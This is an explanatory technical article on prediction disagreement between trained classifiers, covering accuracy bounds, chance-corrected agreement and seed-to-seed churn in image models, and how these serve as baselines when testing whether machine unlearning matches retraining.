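# Prediction disagreement between two trained models, and its use in judging whether unlearning matches retraining

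## What prediction disagreement measures and what accuracy leaves out

Prediction disagreement is how often two trained classifiers give different labels to the same inputs. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of an animal for a photograph, or "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the fraction of inputs it labels correctly. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but make mistakes on different inputs, so the choice between them can change whether a particular applicant is approved.

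Prediction disagreement matters wherever one model replaces another. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender whose new, more accurate model rejects applicants the old one would have approved. Disagreement also matters in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of some training data from a finished model. One test of unlearning counts the predictions on which the altered model differs from a model trained from scratch without that data. Interpreting that count requires knowing how often two models would differ without any unlearning.

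### The disagreement rate

Take two models, A and B, and a stated set of n inputs. Run both models on every input, count the inputs that get different labels, and divide by n:

disagreement rate = (number of inputs x with A(x) ≠ B(x)) / n

The disagreement rate is 0 when the two models agree on the label for every input and 1 when they disagree on every input. Engineers call it churn, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also lists the names "jitter" and "Hamming prediction difference."

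The formula doesn't use true labels, so disagreement can be measured on unlabeled inputs. Madani, Pennock and Flake used it for this reason in *Co-Validation*, an early study from 2004 of two-class tasks with few labeled examples. They trained two classifiers on separate halves of the labeled data, measured their disagreement on unlabeled data, and used it to estimate the error rate. If training produces a model that is wrong about input x with probability e, two independently trained models disagree about x with probability 2e(1 − e), which is twice the variance of the error on that input. This probability is 1/2 when half of all trained models get x wrong, and it falls to zero when they all do. Low disagreement therefore does not prove low error. For example, a learner that always outputs the same label produces models that never disagree, but they can have a high error rate.

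A Google team, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, introduced the term "churn" in 2016 in *Launch and Iterate*. When a model in a commercial product is updated, the new version corrects some old mistakes ("wins") and introduces new ones ("losses"), and an engineer has to decide whether the wins outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain. The team describes running both versions on a billion unlabeled examples, collecting those on which the predictions differ, and getting true labels for examples from that collection.

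The definition of prediction disagreement includes the set of inputs on which the two models are compared. Watson-Daniels and colleagues make this set a third argument in their formula, beside the two models, and a disagreement rate means little unless the set is specified. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), the churn of ordinary training on one dataset varied by 5.6 percentage points across three random splits into training and test examples. The paper attributes this to the make-up of the test set, though a new split also changes the training examples. The difference in churn between two training methods on the same split varied less, by at most 3.9 points, which is a reason to compare disagreement rates only when they are measured on the same inputs.

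### How far accuracy pins it down

The accuracies of two models bound their disagreement rate but don't determine it. If the models have error rates a and b, with a ≥ b, their disagreement rate is at least a − b and at most a + b (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1).

The lower bound holds because the worse model is wrong and the better model is right on at least a fraction a − b of the inputs, and their labels differ on those inputs. The upper bound holds because two different labels cannot both be correct. At least one model is therefore wrong wherever the two disagree, which can happen on at most a fraction a + b of the inputs.

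Cormier and colleagues illustrate the range with a classifier at 90% accuracy and a replacement at 91%. In the best case, the new model keeps every correct answer and corrects the old model's errors on another 1% of inputs. Churn is then 1%, every change is a win, and labeling about 10 of the changed examples is enough to establish the improvement. In the worst case, the two models make their errors on separate inputs. Churn is then 19%, each change has a 10/19 probability of being a win, and the engineer needs almost 1,000 labeled changes to be confident that the new model is better. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that two models with the same error rate e can have a disagreement rate anywhere from 0 to 2e.

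A more typical case falls between those extremes. In this example, models A and B each label the same 1,000 inputs in a task with more than two classes. The counts below are invented, so the figures calculated from them, here and later, are illustrative and not published results.

| Outcome | Inputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 860 | same |
| Only A right | 40 | different |
| Only B right | 50 | different |
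| Both wrong, same wrong label | 30 | same |
| Both wrong, different wrong labels | 20 | different |

A is right on 900 inputs and B on 910, so the accuracies are again 90% and 91%. The models' labels differ on 40 + 50 + 20 = 110 inputs, a disagreement rate of 11%. If B replaces A, 5 of those 11 points are corrected mistakes, 4 are new mistakes, and 2 are wrong labels replaced by other wrong labels. The accuracies show only the net gain of 5 − 4 = 1 point. The last 2 points don't affect them, although a user who gets "lynx" instead of "fox" for a picture of a dog has received a different answer. The disagreement rate can be computed without true labels, but they are needed to split it into these parts.

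The same table shows how strongly the disagreement rate depends on the inputs. The models disagree on 40 of the 900 inputs that A gets right (4.4%) and on 70 of the 100 that it gets wrong (70%). Testing the same two models only on hard inputs would therefore give a rate many times higher than testing them only on easy ones.

### Sampling error

If the 1,000 inputs are a random sample from a larger population, the observed 11% is an estimate of the disagreement rate in that population. Its standard error is the square root of d(1 − d)/n, where d is the rate and n is the number of inputs. For d = 0.11 and n = 1,000, that is 0.0099, or about 1 percentage point, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 13%. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs, which is often feasible because the inputs need no labels. With 100,000 inputs, the standard error falls to a tenth of a percentage point.

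These 1,000 inputs show that A and B differ, but not which is better. Exactly one model is right on 90 of them, and B is the right one on 50 of those, or 56%. According to the table that Cormier and colleagues give for such counts, even with 100 such inputs, a model would have to be right on at least 59 to reach the conventional 5% level of significance.

The standard error accounts for randomness in which test inputs were sampled, but not for randomness in training. Repeating the training would produce slightly different versions of A and B, and adding test inputs doesn't reduce that source of uncertainty.

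### Correcting for chance

Two accurate models agree on most inputs because both are usually right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items. The paper concludes that this raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy.

The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists devised to compare human raters:

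kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two models agree only as often as they would by chance. The agreement expected by chance depends on what kappa compares. The 2023 survey applies kappa to the labels themselves and calculates expected agreement from how often each model uses each label. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applies kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong, and calls the result error consistency. With accuracies p and q, independent errors give an expected agreement of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

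For A and B that is 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.828, so independent models would differ in correctness on 17.2% of inputs. In a two-class task, 17.2% would also be the expected disagreement rate, because two wrong answers are always the same. This example has more classes, so the 17.2% should be compared with the 9% of inputs on which exactly one model is right. The 11% disagreement rate also includes inputs on which both models are wrong in different ways. Kappa for correctness is 1 − 9/17.2, or about 0.48. Kappa for labels is 1 − 11/90, or about 0.88, if both models use ten labels equally often. A reader who isn't told which version a reported kappa is can badly misinterpret it.

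*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives an interpretation of kappa for right-or-wrong outcomes. When two models have equal accuracy, kappa is the fraction of outcomes that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement. A and B have nearly equal accuracy, so a kappa of 0.48 means roughly half copied. The paper also shows that kappa is undefined when both models are perfect, and 0 when exactly one is, whatever the other's accuracy. If the accuracies differ, kappa cannot reach 1. Estimates of kappa are also noisy, and in the paper's simulations the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

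The larger difficulty for judging unlearning is that agreement is compared with what independent errors would produce, and two models of the same family easily exceed that level. Networks with the same design and training data find many of the same inputs hard, so their errors are not expected to be independent. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that even image classifiers of quite different designs erred on the same images far more often than chance would predict. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed popular results of this kind in 2025 and confirmed the broad gap between humans and machines, but found that many of the reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

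### What a label throws away

Most classifiers compute a score or probability for every label and output the label with the highest one. The disagreement rate uses only that output, so it ignores the margin, which measures how far one label is ahead of the alternatives, such as the gap between a model's highest and second-highest probabilities.

Suppose one model gives "fox" a probability of 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, and another model has the two figures reversed. Their outputs are almost identical, but the input counts as a full disagreement. If instead one model gives "fox" 0.99 and the other gives it 0.51, the second is much less confident, but the input counts as agreement because both predict "fox". An unlearning procedure could lower the confidence of thousands of predictions in this way without changing the disagreement rate.

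Several softer measures keep this information. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, propose surrogate churn. In its basic form, it divides each model's probabilities by that model's largest one, adds up the absolute differences between the two models across labels, and halves the sum. This gives 0.04 for the near-tie above and 0.48 for the loss of confidence, so it ranks the two cases in the opposite order from the label count. Using this measure, they found that churn between image classifiers was not merely an effect of near-ties, since the probabilities themselves differed substantially from run to run. Cormier and colleagues had earlier defined a "smooth churn" with an adjustable confidence threshold, but unlike surrogate churn, it requires the true label.

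The count of changed labels is still worth reporting. When a decision follows automatically from the label, a changed label means a different decision for the applicant or patient, and the percentage of changed labels is easy to understand. But it is a poor guide to how much a model's outputs have shifted without crossing a decision boundary, so a study that relies on it alone can miss a large change.

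### Unlearning, editing and retraining

Interest in unlearning grew largely out of data protection law. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a model may already have been trained on the data when the request arrives. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report commissioned by the EU's data protection board, describes the direct remedy of discarding the model, deleting the data, and training again on what is left. This works well for small models, but retraining large ones is expensive, so researchers look for procedures that adjust the existing model instead.

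The original model is trained on all the data. The forget set consists of the training examples whose influence is to be removed, and the retain set is everything else. An unlearning procedure turns the original model into an unlearned model. The retrained model, which some papers call the oracle, is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It serves as the standard of comparison because the forget set had no influence on it.

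A model that has unlearned in this sense may still classify some of the forget set correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset of shapes from which someone deletes two circles and a star. A retrained model still recognizes the deleted circles because many others remain, but it gets the deleted star wrong because stars are rare. A good unlearned model should do the same. Shrishak lists a technique that deliberately makes the model misclassify the deleted examples, which on the circles would move its predictions further from the retrained model's.

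Triantafillou and colleagues would rename this goal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behavior, of which the forget set supplies only samples. Editing is broader still. It means changing what a model outputs, perhaps to correct a fact or suppress a kind of answer, and an editor need not name any training example. *Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely people use "machine unlearning" for language models, argues that changing outputs can serve many practical ends, but unlearning requires a precisely specified forget set and a result close to the model retrained without it. The rate of disagreement with a retrained model is directly relevant to unlearning in this sense, but it is informative about an edit only if the aim was to match retraining on altered data.

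### Why one retrained model is not enough

Training involves chance, so there is no single retrained model. A network's weights start at random values, and the training examples arrive in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Running the same procedure on the same data with a new seed produces different weights, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that the two resulting models may frequently give different predictions. Shrishak argues that because retraining can lead to different models, matching one particular retrained model may be the wrong target for unlearning.

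Formal definitions deal with this by comparing distributions. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues quote, for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set must equal the probability that retraining does, up to a multiplicative factor and a small additive allowance. This is called retraining equivalence, and it means that over random seeds, an unlearned model should behave as a retrained model would. Any one retrained model is a single draw from the distribution that serves as the standard, so testing the definition properly requires many unlearned and retrained models, which takes a lot of compute.

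A check that takes less compute is the seed baseline, the disagreement rate between two models trained in the same way on the same data with different seeds. For an unlearning test, that means training two models on the retain set and comparing them on the inputs used for the unlearned model. Suppose A in the example is the unlearned model, B is a retrained one, and they disagree on 11% of the inputs. If a second retrained model disagrees with B on 10.5% of the same inputs, the 11% is not evidence that unlearning fell short. If the two retrained models disagree on only 4%, a change of seed does not explain the remaining 7 points, and that gap is far too large to result from the choice of 1,000 inputs.

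Zero disagreement with a retrained model is the wrong target for unlearning, because a second model retrained with another seed would also disagree with the first on some predictions, even though neither was trained on the forget set.

A baseline computed from one pair of retrained models is a single value, and another pair might give a different one. Five models give ten pairs, but the pairs share models, so they are not ten independent measurements. An unlearned model that matches the baseline rate is not necessarily equivalent to a retrained one. Two retrained models may disagree on borderline inputs scattered across the test set, while the unlearned model disagrees with them just as often but mostly on inputs that resemble the forget set. This difference is hard to detect when the forget set is small. If deleting the data should change the answers to 10 of the 1,000 test inputs, an unlearned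 model that gets all 10 wrong adds at most 1 point to the disagreement rate, about as much as the standard error.

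## Image classifiers retrained with new random seeds: how much they disagree and why

Researchers measure the seed baseline by training the same network several times and comparing the results, because it can't be worked out from a model's accuracy. The usual reference is a 2021 study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues at Google Research. For each of five image datasets, they trained one network ten times, each time with new starting weights, a new data order and new random crops and mirror flips of the training images. Most of the networks were ResNets, common image classifiers whose names end in their number of layers.

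| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Disagreement rate | Among correctly classified inputs | Among misclassified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | ResNet-56 | 93.97% | 5.72% | 2.62% | 53.82% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, 100 classes) | ResNet-56 | 73.26% | 26.77% | 11.42% | 68.77% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet-v2-50 | 76% | 15.22% | 5.87% | 44.77% |
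| SVHN (house numbers) | LeNet5 | 87.16% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 70.39% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | ResNet-v2-50 | 60.97% | 26.99% | 9.45% | 54.28% |

The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks varied little across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, but a typical pair gave different labels to about 570 of the 10,000 test images.

The last two columns show disagreement separately for images the first run gets right and images it gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, a second run disagrees with 2.62% of the first run's correct labels and 53.82% of its wrong ones. So more than half of the first run's wrong labels are specific to that run rather than a consistent result of the training method.

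The paper does not split its disagreement figures as was done earlier for models A and B, but the split can be calculated from its published rates. The two runs are interchangeable, so "first right, second wrong" should be as common as the reverse. On CIFAR-10, exactly one model is right in about 4.9 of the 5.7 percentage points of disagreement, and both are wrong in different ways in the other 0.8. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, both are wrong in about 6.3 of the 15.2 points, so a large part of the seed baseline there consists of one wrong label replacing another.

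### Fixing one source of chance at a time

To find the cause, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-10 five times under each of several conditions. To fix the data order, they stored the altered images in advance, so every run saw the same images in the same sequence. With nothing fixed, runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) disagreed on 7.96% of test images. The table shows the results when runs shared one or both sources of chance, on a CPU and on a GPU, the parallel processor used to train most networks.

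| Shared by all runs | Disagreement on CPU | Disagreement on GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 5.74% | 5.85% |
| Data order | 7.87% | 7.73% |
| Both | 0% | 3.7% |

The effect of fixing the data order depends on whether the starting weights are also fixed. It barely changes disagreement while the weights vary, but it removes all the remaining disagreement on a CPU once they are fixed. It therefore makes little sense to attribute a share of the 7.96% to data order. Accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 91.8% in all these conditions.

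The 3.7% in the last row comes from the hardware. Two GPU runs with the same starting weights and the same data had different weights within 100 training steps. On a CPU, the weights were still identical after 10,000 steps.

### How identical calculations give different results

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1.

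A GPU splits a large sum among many units that work in parallel. Some fast routines add the partial results in the order they arrive, which can change from run to run. *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks* (2021) lists floating-point arithmetic and speed-optimized matrix calculations among the sources of this variation.

The initial differences are tiny. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested one operation in cuDNN, a widely used library of GPU routines, and found that its output varied by 0.003%. No random seed controls this variation. Engineers can only switch it off, and doing so slowed the library by about 15%.

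Such small errors can still account for most of the spread between runs. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) fixed the starting weights and the data order, but more than 80% of the standard deviation in test loss (the error score that training tries to reduce) remained. They concluded that the GPU was the dominant source of variation. Summers and Dinneen's experiments suggest instead that almost any source would have looked dominant if tested alone.

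### A change of one bit

Summers and Dinneen trained a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10, reaching 90% accuracy, and varied one source of randomness at a time over 100 runs each. The average disagreement was 10.7% when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% for data order, 10.7% for image augmentation and 10.5% for nondeterminism in cuDNN. Varying everything at once also gave 10.7%.

They then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. In each run they picked one weight and moved it to the next number the computer can represent, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Everything else stayed the same. The resulting models disagreed on 10.6% of test images, almost as many as models with entirely different seeds.

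The difference grows because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. In one pair of models, the accuracies were 0.18 points apart after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and 10.42 points apart after the third. By the end of training, both models were about 90% accurate but had different weights.

The result also held on ImageNet, where a one-bit change gave 20.6% disagreement and all sources together gave 20.7%, and for a small language model (17.7% and 17.4%). It was weaker on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits (0.30% and 0.56%). Linear models, which have no hidden layers, were the clear exception, because a one-bit change did not alter their label for any test image.

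Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the test and found that the outcome depends on how long training lasts. He multiplied one weight by 1.001 at the start of training. In short runs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions, compared with about 8.5% for networks with different seeds. After 128 epochs, the two rates were nearly the same, at 5.14% and 5.19%. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, similarly found that in small networks the effects of the separate sources of randomness could be distinguished after 2 epochs but not after 50.

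Training length doesn't explain everything. The Google team trained on CIFAR-10 for 450 epochs, and fixing the starting weights still lowered disagreement from 7.96% to 5.74%. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with identical data and randomness after slightly altering one of them. They found that training was less sensitive to the alteration when it used larger batches or a more gradual warm-up, the period at the start when the step size is raised. The Google team used batches of 1,024 and a 15-epoch warm-up, while Summers and Dinneen used batches of 512 and a 3-epoch warm-up. These differences may account for part of the gap between the two teams' results, but neither team tested this.

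The timing of a disturbance also matters. Kwok and colleagues found that a small change had much less effect if they made it after the first 0.5% of training. But when Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let them vary, the final accuracies were spread almost as widely as when the runs varied from the start. These findings are compatible because Kwok and colleagues made a single change, while Summers and Dinneen let new randomness enter at every later step.

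This sensitivity matters for unlearning because deleting even one training example changes the weights by far more than one bit. A model retrained without that example can be expected to differ from the original by roughly the seed baseline, even if both use the same seed and the example had no lasting influence of its own. Reusing the original seed therefore does not reliably remove the noise from the comparison.

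### The baseline depends on the training recipe

Later measurements show how much the baseline varies on a single dataset. For *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) trained three models per setting and compared each pair. The table lists one of their CIFAR-10 results alongside the earlier ones.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Disagreement rate | Study |
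|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 | 90.0% | 10.7% | Summers and Dinneen |
| ResNet-32 | 91.66% | 7.96% | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
| ResNet-56 | 93.97% | 5.72% | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | 95.25% | 3.78% | Morales-Brotons and colleagues |

More accurate networks disagree less here, in line with the upper bound given earlier. The training recipe also affects disagreement, even when the network stays the same. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues turned off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, disagreement between ResNet-56 models on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.72% to 8.4% and accuracy fell by 2.35 percentage points. If an unlearning study takes its baseline disagreement from another paper, that baseline could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

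### Confidence and changed labels

The full form of surrogate churn, the softer measure defined earlier, raises each rescaled probability to a power α. As α grows, every value below 1 shrinks toward zero, leaving only the top label, so the measure approaches the ordinary disagreement rate. In illustrative calculations for the earlier near-tie between "fox" and "dog", surrogate churn rises from 0.04 at α = 1, the basic form, to 0.33 at α = 10 and 0.98 at α = 100.

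At α = 1, Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured surrogate churn of 6.41% on CIFAR-10, 37.19% on CIFAR-100 and 35.01% on ImageNet. They concluded from these figures that near-ties alone do not explain churn. However, the figures are averages over all test inputs, so they don't show how far the probabilities moved on the inputs whose labels changed. With more than two classes, the measure can exceed 100% because small differences on many unlikely labels add up, so the ImageNet figure is not a fraction of images.

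The same team proved a lemma that connects changed labels to confidence. A model's margin is the gap between its two highest probabilities, and D is the sum, over all labels, of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. By this lemma, the two models can give different labels only if D is at least as large as the smaller of their margins.

To prove this, suppose model 1 ranks "fox" first by a margin of 0.3, so its probability is at least 0.3 higher than any other label's. If model 2 ranks "dog" first, the lead of "fox" over "dog" must have fallen from at least 0.3 to zero or below. The probabilities of those two labels must together have changed by at least 0.3, and D includes both changes. Using both models' margins gives a stronger bound, which the paper does not state. D must be at least the sum of the two margins, because "fox" leads "dog" by at least the first margin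 in model 1 and trails it by at least the second in model 2.

By the lemma, a small D rules out a changed label on a confident prediction, but D can be large without such a change. Among 100 small networks trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, Banerjee and colleagues found two that had similar accuracy and disagreed about equally with the average of the other models, although one made many more uncertain predictions.

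### Training models to disagree less

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried both ways of reducing disagreement that the lemma suggests: making each model more confident and bringing the probabilities of different runs closer together.

Rewarding confidence reduced disagreement only slightly, from 15.22% to 14.92% on ImageNet. It also worsened calibration, increasing the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy from 3.7 to 6.2 points.

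Co-distillation, which brings the probabilities together, worked much better. It trains two networks side by side and adds a penalty when their probabilities differ:

total loss = loss of network 1 + loss of network 2 + β × (average distance between their probabilities)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the symmetric KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and keeping it small also keeps D small. The team increased the penalty gradually because an untrained network's predictions are not useful for training the other network. After training, they kept one network and discarded the other.

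The disagreement rates below compare networks kept from separate co-distillation runs, which never had any contact during training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Co-distillation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.72% | 4.29% | +0.66 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.77% | 17.70% | +3.32 points |
| ImageNet | 15.22% | 11.45% | +0.74 points |

On ImageNet, disagreement fell by 3.8 points while accuracy rose by less than one point, so the method does more than correct mistakes. It also improved calibration, but it requires roughly twice as much training.

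Methods that need less computation have since given similar reductions. Morales-Brotons and colleagues kept a running average of a network's weights during training and used the average as the final model. With almost no extra computation, this lowered disagreement between ResNet-18 models from 18.84% to 11.69% on CIFAR-100 and from 29.36% to 15.32% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They report that averaging outperforms co-distillation, but the two methods were tested on different networks with different starting points. In relative terms, calculated from the published rates, averaging reduced disagreement on CIFAR-100 by 38%, and the best version of co-distillation reduced it by 36%.

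Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks also reduces disagreement. Summers and Dinneen found that it fell from 10.7% between single networks to 6.9% between groups of two and 2.0% between groups of twenty. This reduction may not carry over to changes in the training data, since *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* found that neither weight averaging nor combining networks consistently lowered disagreement when the data were resampled.

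In an unlearning test, a lower baseline makes it easier to detect a given departure from retraining. But the original, unlearned and retrained models would all have to come from the same modified recipe, and the result would apply only to models trained that way.

### Pretrained models

The networks in these studies started from random weights. Many developers now start from a model pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it on a smaller one. Every fine-tuning run can then start from the same weights, which removes one source of randomness.

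Recent evidence suggests that starting from a pretrained network makes training much more stable, though most of it doesn't count how many predicted labels change. Kwok and colleagues measured the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's. By this measure, pretrained networks were orders of magnitude less sensitive to small changes than randomly initialized ones. More pretraining did not always help. The longest-pretrained version of BERT, a language model from 2018, had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks, and the newer language model OLMo also became less stable with longer pretraining. A barrier of zero also doesn't mean that two networks agree, because they can still treat individual inputs differently.

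The pretraining seed can also cause disagreement. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seed and reached similar pretraining loss. After fine-tuning on the same task, their accuracy on inputs unlike the fine-tuning examples ranged from 7% to 50%. By the lower bound given earlier, the models at the two extremes must disagree on at least 43% of those inputs. The researchers also fine-tuned seven of the models with fourteen seeds each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models near the boundary between success and failure.

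Recent evidence also suggests that disagreement is concentrated on particular inputs. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) compared the internal representations of three pretrained vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, and found that one model's representation of an image could be used to predict how much the models would differ on it. These were different models rather than reruns of one model, so the result only indirectly supports the pattern in the 2021 figures.

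For pretrained models, the right baseline depends on which stage of training used the forget set. If the forget set was in the fine-tuning data, retraining means fine-tuning again from the same pretrained weights, so the baseline should vary only the fine-tuning seed. If it was in the pretraining data, retraining means repeating the pretraining too, and a baseline that varies only the fine-tuning seed could show far too little disagreement.

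## Two runs of the same training: disagreement, test error and variance in accuracy

The seed baseline is an average over inputs, and some inputs contribute much more to it than others. Nearly every run gives the same label to a clear photograph, while an ambiguous one may get a different label each time. Calculating the disagreement rate for each input separately gives a formula for the baseline. The formula also relates disagreement to the error rate and to how much accuracy varies from run to run.

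### One input and many runs

Imagine training the same network a very large number of times, changing only the seed, and showing every finished model the same input x. Let p_k(x) be the share of runs that give x the label k. Two runs with separate seeds both choose label k with probability p_k(x)², so the probability that they agree is the sum of these squares over all labels. This gives

expected disagreement = average over x of [1 − Σ_k p_k(x)²]

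If a share p of runs choose the first of two classes, the bracket becomes 2p(1 − p), the two-class formula given earlier. For example, the bracket equals 32% when 80% of runs choose the same class. With K classes, its highest possible value is 1 − 1/K.

The bracket is also a sum of variances, one for each label. Suppose a run scores 1 if it gives x the label k and 0 if it doesn't. Across seeds, that score has variance p_k(1 − p_k), and adding these variances over the labels gives 1 − Σ p_k². Expected disagreement therefore measures how much the labels vary across seeds. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a more general version that covers predicted probabilities as well as labels.

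An estimate of disagreement from a few runs should count only pairs of different runs. If eight of ten runs predict "fox" and two predict "dog", 16 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 35.6%. Putting 0.8 and 0.2 into the formula gives only 32%, because the formula also counts each run as agreeing with itself.

### Disagreement close to test error

Under the bounds given earlier, two models with the same error rate e can have a disagreement rate of up to 2e. In several early experiments, the disagreement rate was close to e.

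In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of classifiers on separate random parts of a training set, using the same training procedure for both. They compared how often the two classifiers agreed on test inputs with how often one of them was right. The two rates were close for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for kernel methods, and for decision trees on 92 small tasks. They stayed close even when the classifiers were inaccurate. For example, two models that were each right half the time on a ten-class task agreed about half the time, although they could have agreed much less often if they made different mistakes, or much more often if they made similar ones.

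Jiang and colleagues tested in 2021 whether this still holds when both models are trained on the same data. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 variants on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, changing settings such as width, depth and batch size from pair to pair. As expected, sharing data brought the two models' predictions closer together, but only slightly. Test error was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the disagreement rate when the models were trained on separate data, and 1.0 to 1.3 times when they were trained on the same data and differed only in starting weights or data order.

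The table gives averages from a further experiment, in which they trained 100 models per condition on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 training examples.

| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Training both models on the same data lowered disagreement by four or five points. Models retrained for an unlearning test all learn from the same retain set, so the last two rows are the relevant ones for a seed baseline. Disagreement varied by only about 2 points from pair to pair, so a single pair gave a fair estimate of the average.

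Disagreement tracked large differences in error better than small ones. Across all the networks in a plot, R², the share of the variation in error that a straight-line fit to disagreement explains, was generally above 0.85. It dropped to around 0.7 among only the networks trained with altered copies of the images, or among only those trained without them.

### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

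The definition of disagreement doesn't use the true labels, so its match with test error needs an explanation. Nakkiran and Bansal checked inputs individually and found that many had more disagreement than error, many others had more error than disagreement, and the differences roughly canceled out. They therefore rejected the simple explanation that every model gets the easy inputs right and guesses at random on the hard ones. If that were true, a second model's guess would match the first model's as often as the true label does, and disagreement would equal error on every input.

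Jiang and colleagues traced the balance to calibration. The share p_k(x) can be treated as the probability that the collection of runs assigns to label k. The collection is calibrated if, among the inputs that a share q of the runs label k, a fraction q have label k. Jordan gives the example of the test images that 30% to 40% of networks label "cat". If the collection is calibrated, 30% to 40% of those images are cats.

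The equality then follows in three steps:

1. A randomly chosen run is right about x with probability p_k(x), where k is the true label of x. Expected accuracy is the average of this probability over all inputs.
2. Take one label k and all the inputs on which p_k(x) = q. By calibration, a fraction q of them truly have label k, and a random run gets each of those right with probability q. Label k therefore adds q × q = q² to the average accuracy on this group.
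3. Adding up over all groups and all labels gives an expected accuracy equal to the average of Σ p_k(x)². That is also the expected rate of agreement between two runs, so expected error equals expected disagreement.

In other words, calibration makes the true label behave like the answer of one more run.

An example shows how much that condition matters. If 80% of runs agree on each of 100 inputs in a two-class task, two runs are expected to disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the inputs. The error rate depends on how often the majority of runs is right.

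| Majority label is right on | Expected disagreement | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of the 100 inputs | 32% | 20% |
| 80 of the 100 inputs | 32% | 32% |
| 60 of the 100 inputs | 32% | 44% |

In the middle row, the true labels follow the same odds as the runs' predictions. A random run then has a 20% chance of error on the 80 inputs where the majority is right and an 80% chance on the 20 where it is wrong. The average is 32%, but no single input has that error rate. The equality can therefore hold for a test set and fail on every input in it, so the disagreement on one input is a poor estimate of the chance of error there.

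### Where the equality fails

The rates that Bhojanapalli and colleagues published in 2021 allow a check on five datasets. The first two columns of figures below come from their results, and the last two are calculated from their separate disagreement rates for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

| Dataset | Test error | Disagreement rate | Both runs give the same wrong label | First run right, second wrong |
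|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.03% | 5.72% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.74% | 26.77% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| SVHN | 12.84% | 14.3% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet | 24% | 15.22% | 13.3% | 4.5% |
| iNaturalist | 39.03% | 26.99% | 17.8% | 5.8% |

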